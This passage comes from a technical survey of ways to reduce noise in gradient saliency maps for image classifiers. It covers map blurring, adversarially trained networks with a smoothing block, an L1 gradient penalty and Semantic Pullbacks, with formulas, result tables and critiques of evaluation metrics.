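5. Test the remaining candidates for fidelity. Delete patches about as wide as the smallest feature that matters, as Hesse and colleagues did with larger ones, and correlate the fall in the logit with the sum of the signed scores in each patch. Run this for the unblurred map as well. Adding up the scores in a patch already lets opposite signs cancel, so a blur has little to add unless the patches are very small. If the correlation drops clearly after blurring, score is leaving the patches that earned it, and the kernel is too wide.

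6. Take the smallest kernel that passes and gives a readable map, and report its size, standard deviation and treatment of the edges.

The fifth step must use the same patches for every kernel. If the tester instead used faint shadows shaped like each kernel, every S-IxG map would pass, because its scores are defined as the response to those shadows.

Insertion and deletion are a poor replacement for this test. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* introduced DiffID, the difference between the two scores, to reduce the effect of partly erased images looking unlike the training data. But DiffID rose when Elliott and colleagues merely blurred their maps, so using it to choose $K$ could favour a wide kernel, as the grids do.

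## Smoothing inside the network instead of on the map

Blurring a map gives a coarser view of the same classifier. Another approach is to train a classifier whose gradient is less noisy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) put a small Gaussian filter inside the network and trained it to resist tiny harmful changes to its images. People preferred the resulting maps, but they come from a new classifier that makes more mistakes than the original.

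### Where the filter sits

Bhusal and colleagues insert a block after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map (the array that one filter produces) with a 3×3 kernel, mixes the channels with learned weights $W$ and adds the result to the unblurred feature maps $A$:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + W\,G_\sigma(A) .$$

On the way back, a gradient $v$ from the layers above becomes

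$$v + G_\sigma(W^{T}v) ,$$

apart from edge effects. The original gradient therefore passes through intact, speckle included, and the block adds a blurred copy. Take a single channel with a mixing weight of 1 and a kernel that averages nine positions equally. An even gradient doubles, while a checkerboard of +1 and −1 grows by only a ninth. With a mixing weight of −1, the even gradient would vanish and most of the checkerboard would remain. Whether the block favours broad structure therefore depends on what the network learns.

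The 3×3 kernel may be almost flat in practice. Bhusal and colleagues give a formula that sets its standard deviation from the width of the image. For an image 32 pixels wide, the standard deviation is 5.15, so the kernel's corners get 96% of the centre's weight. If the formula used the kernel's width instead, the standard deviation would be 0.8 and the corners would get 21%.

### What adversarial training does to the gradient

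Adversarial training alters each training image to make it as hard as possible for the current network, then trains the network on the altered image. It repeatedly moves each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, but never by more than $\epsilon$ in total. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Bhusal and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and to 1/255 for Imagenette.

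A first-order estimate shows why this affects the map. If $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $\delta$ the change to the image, the largest rise in the loss is about

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\; \delta\cdot\nabla\mathcal L = \epsilon\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_i}\right| ,$$

because the attack can move every pixel in its own worst direction. With a loss gradient of (2, −1) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss rises by 0.3. Training on such images therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. Many faint gradients scattered over the background add up to a large penalty, so they tend to shrink unless they help classification enough to offset it. A penalty on squared gradients would hardly affect a value of 0.01.

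### Natural, adversarial and smoothed training

For each dataset, Bhusal and colleagues trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with the smoothing block. They computed raw gradients and IG on 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly.

They measured sparsity with the Gini index. Sort the absolute scores of the $d$ pixel values from smallest to largest and call them $s_1$ to $s_d$. Then

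$$\mathrm{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d} .$$

A map with the same score on every pixel has an index of 0. A four-pixel map with all its score on one pixel has an index of 0.75, and the maximum approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows.

Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the logits $z$:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)} ,$$

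where $\phi$ is the map, $x'$ runs over nearby images with the same predicted label, and the division in the numerator is pixel by pixel. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini, raw gradient | Gini, IG | ROS, raw gradient | ROS, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Natural | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 0.77 | 11.03 | 7.26 |
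| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette | Natural | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 2.74 | 5.56 |
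| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 0.67 | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the raw gradient much sparser on the two sets of small images but lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. On Imagenette, it raised the Gini index by only 0.02 and lowered accuracy by 25.5 points, and smoothing lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points.

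Sparsity is also not the same as a lack of speckle. Shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change its Gini index, so a few isolated specks can score higher than a compact patch. *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) lists sparsity and connectedness as properties that gradient maps often lack, but the Gini index doesn't measure connectedness.

### How stable the maps are

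When Bhusal and colleagues added visible noise to the images without changing the predicted label, the maps of the naturally trained networks changed most. Adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing improved them further, most clearly on Imagenette.

The order is different under ROS. Adversarial training worsened ROS in all six comparisons, and smoothing reversed part of the decline. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between sparsity and stability, but the ROS formula could also produce this pattern. Adversarial training makes the logits respond less to small changes, which shrinks the denominator. A sparse map also has many scores near zero, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much in the numerator as a rise from 1 to 2. A map can therefore change less after adversarial training and still get a worse ROS.

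The evidence that smoothing helps ROS is also thin. For the raw gradient on CIFAR-10, smoothing improved ROS by only 0.01, and placing the block later in the network made ROS slightly worse than having no block. If the stated standard deviation is right, the Gaussian is nearly identical to a mean filter, which averages all nine positions equally. Yet for IG on Fashion-MNIST, ROS was 8.56 with the Gaussian, 10.18 with the mean filter, and 9.19 with no filter. Differences between training runs might therefore be larger than the effect of smoothing. The paper reports no spread over repeated runs, and it lists the smoothed network's ROS for IG on CIFAR-10 as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another.

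The experiments also don't include a naturally trained network with the smoothing block, so we can't tell what the filter would do without adversarial training, or whether it could give cleaner maps with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Bhusal and colleagues motivate their approach with a bound for a model with one layer, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function:

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\| .$$

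The gradient of a less curved function changes less from one input to another. But every gradient of this model is a multiple of $w$, so the scores in its map can change in size or sign while their relative values stay fixed. The bound therefore can't explain why a deep network's map is speckled or why blurring feature maps should help.

### The study with human raters

Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated raw gradient maps for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. Each student saw the maps from all three networks in random order, without knowing which network each came from. For each map, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification.

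| Training | Sufficiency | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial training. Smoothing added 0.34 to sufficiency and only 0.06 to trust, although 58% of participants chose the smoothed network's maps as the most comprehensible when they saw all three side by side.

These ratings measure how convincing a map looks. Unlike participants in the study by Yeh and colleagues, the raters did not have to predict what a network would do or identify what it relied on. Trust ratings rose even though the two adversarially trained networks are about 10 percentage points less accurate.

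### A faithful map of a different classifier

The raw gradient of the smoothed network is still the exact derivative of that network's logit, so its explanation gap is zero and there is no surrogate to justify. Bhusal and colleagues also deleted the highest-scoring pixels, filled them in from neighbouring pixels and measured how far performance fell. Smoothing improved this score for the raw gradient on all three datasets, from 0.13 to 0.19 on Imagenette, but lowered it for IG on two of them. They tested each map on its own network, so the results don't show whether any map describes the naturally trained one.

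On Imagenette, the natural network classifies 96.3% of test images correctly and the smoothed network 66.6%, so the natural network is right and the smoothed one wrong on at least 29.7% of the images. A clean map from the smoothed network can't explain why the natural network classified those images correctly.

Even when both networks give the same label, they may use different evidence. Suppose a faint photographer's mark brightens its pixels by 0.05, and the original network relies on it to recognise gazelles. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an attack can erase the mark from any gazelle photograph and add it to any other picture. Adversarial training therefore discourages the new network from using the mark, and a faithful map of that network would leave it out. Someone who used that map to explain the original network would not see that it relies on the mark.

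None of this matters to a developer who is willing to deploy the new classifier. The developer accepts lower accuracy, and the map then describes the system in use.

### Penalising the gradient during training

Adversarial training penalises the gradient indirectly. Kiritoshi, Tanno and Izumitani (2019), in *L1-Norm Gradient Penalty for Noise Reduction of Attribution Maps*, add a penalty to the loss directly, based on the sum of the absolute gradients. In its simplest form, this gives

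$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}} = \mathcal L + \lambda\sum_i |g_i| ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, this is the first-order approximation of adversarial training with $\lambda = \epsilon$.

The two methods differ when the network is nonlinear around the training image. The penalty depends only on the slope at that image, and a ReLU network can have a gentle slope there and a steep one just across the boundary of a linear region. Adversarial training searches nearby images for these steep slopes. It is also much slower. Each of the 40 attack steps that Bhusal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 requires a gradient, while the penalty requires one gradient and a second backward pass to find how the weights affect it.

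Kiritoshi and colleagues found high noise in networks with batch normalisation, which led them to develop their penalty, and they evaluated it on CIFAR-10. Mehrpanah and colleagues later reported a consistent result, that batch normalisation strengthens high frequencies in the gradient. The link between cleaner gradients and robustness also seems to work in the other direction, since Noack, Ahern and colleagues found that networks trained to have interpretable gradients resisted adversarial changes better.

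### Softer decisions in the backward pass

Semantic Pullbacks (Satkiewicz, 2025, *Tapping into the Black Box*) is the only one of these three approaches that works on an already trained classifier. It keeps the weights and the output and changes only how the signal travels back from the logit to the pixels. The other two change the weights, so even fine-tuning an existing classifier with either of them would produce a new one. RectGrad, from Kim and colleagues, also changes only the backward pass, but it blocks most units, whereas Semantic Pullbacks makes the units' on/off switching gradual.

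At a ReLU with input $z$, Semantic Pullbacks multiplies the signal by $\Phi(z/\tau)$ instead of by 1 or 0. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.6. In a max-pooling window with values $z_1$ to $z_m$, position $i$ gets the share

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.3 .$$

If the two largest values are 5.0 and 4.9 and the others are far lower, the top two get 58% and 42% of the signal, whereas ordinary max-pooling would give all of it to the largest.

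In the two-pixel network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b)$, the raw gradient jumps from (2, −1) to (0, 0), but the softened map changes only from (1.01, −0.51) to (0.99, −0.49). For a single ReLU, SmoothGrad approaches exactly this softened map as the number of noisy copies grows, if the noise on each pixel has the right standard deviation, which is 0.27 here. In a deeper network the two maps match only approximately, and the softened map is generally not the gradient of any function.

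Satkiewicz tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three pretrained networks, including VGG11 with batch normalisation and PVT, a vision transformer. The default settings soften nothing on PVT. The method still differs from the gradient there because it treats attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants, much as DAVE omits the term for how a layer's factors change.

| Network | Map | Infidelity | Focus | Maximum sensitivity |
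|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Raw gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.952 |
| ResNet50 | SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| ResNet50 | Semantic Pullback | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.119 |
| VGG11 | Raw gradient | 100.1 | 0.544 | 0.898 |
| VGG11 | SmoothGrad | 52.0 | 0.562 | 0.781 |
| VGG11 | Semantic Pullback | 16.3 | 0.614 | 0.212 |
| PVT | Raw gradient | 8.9 | 0.557 | 1.034 |
| PVT | SmoothGrad | 8.8 | 0.594 | 0.569 |
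| PVT | Semantic Pullback | 6.3 | 0.617 | 1.066 |

The infidelity test here replaces square patches of the image with noise. Focus measures how much of the attribution in a mosaic falls on pictures of the right class. For ten images on ResNet50, the softened map took 0.097 seconds to compute, compared with 0.064 for the raw gradient and 2.632 for SmoothGrad.

Satkiewicz also replaced the gradient inside SmoothGrad and two other procedures. Across all four methods, three networks and five measures, the replacement clearly improved the result in 46 of 60 comparisons and clearly worsened it in seven, while the other seven were inconclusive. The improvement was more consistent for the convolutional networks (33 of 40 comparisons) than for the transformer (13 of 20).

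The large drop in infidelity applies to changes to whole patches, not to very small changes. The effect of softening also depended on the layer. When Satkiewicz lowered the pooling temperature on VGG11 to 0.01, which nearly restores ordinary max-pooling, infidelity fell from 16.3 to 9.1 but maximum sensitivity rose from 0.212 to 0.555. Softer pooling made the map more stable but worse at predicting the logit, so the uneven routing that causes pooling artefacts may contain some useful information.

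The softened maps may also distinguish less well between classes. On ResNet50, the correlation between the map for the correct class and the map for a random other class averaged 0.06 for softened maps and 0.03 for raw gradients. These averages are close to zero because strong positive and negative correlations cancelled, but the standard deviation was 0.42 for softened maps and 0.23 for raw gradients. Softened maps for two classes are therefore more likely than raw gradients to resemble each other, or each other's negative.

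The result also depends on details of the network that don't affect its output. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z)/10$ are the same function, with a gradient of 0 at $z = -0.1$. With a temperature of $\tau = 0.6$, Semantic Pullbacks gives 0.43 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Satkiewicz uses one temperature for all the ReLUs in a network, although the typical size of their inputs can differ from layer to layer, and suggests adapting the temperature to each layer or unit in future work.
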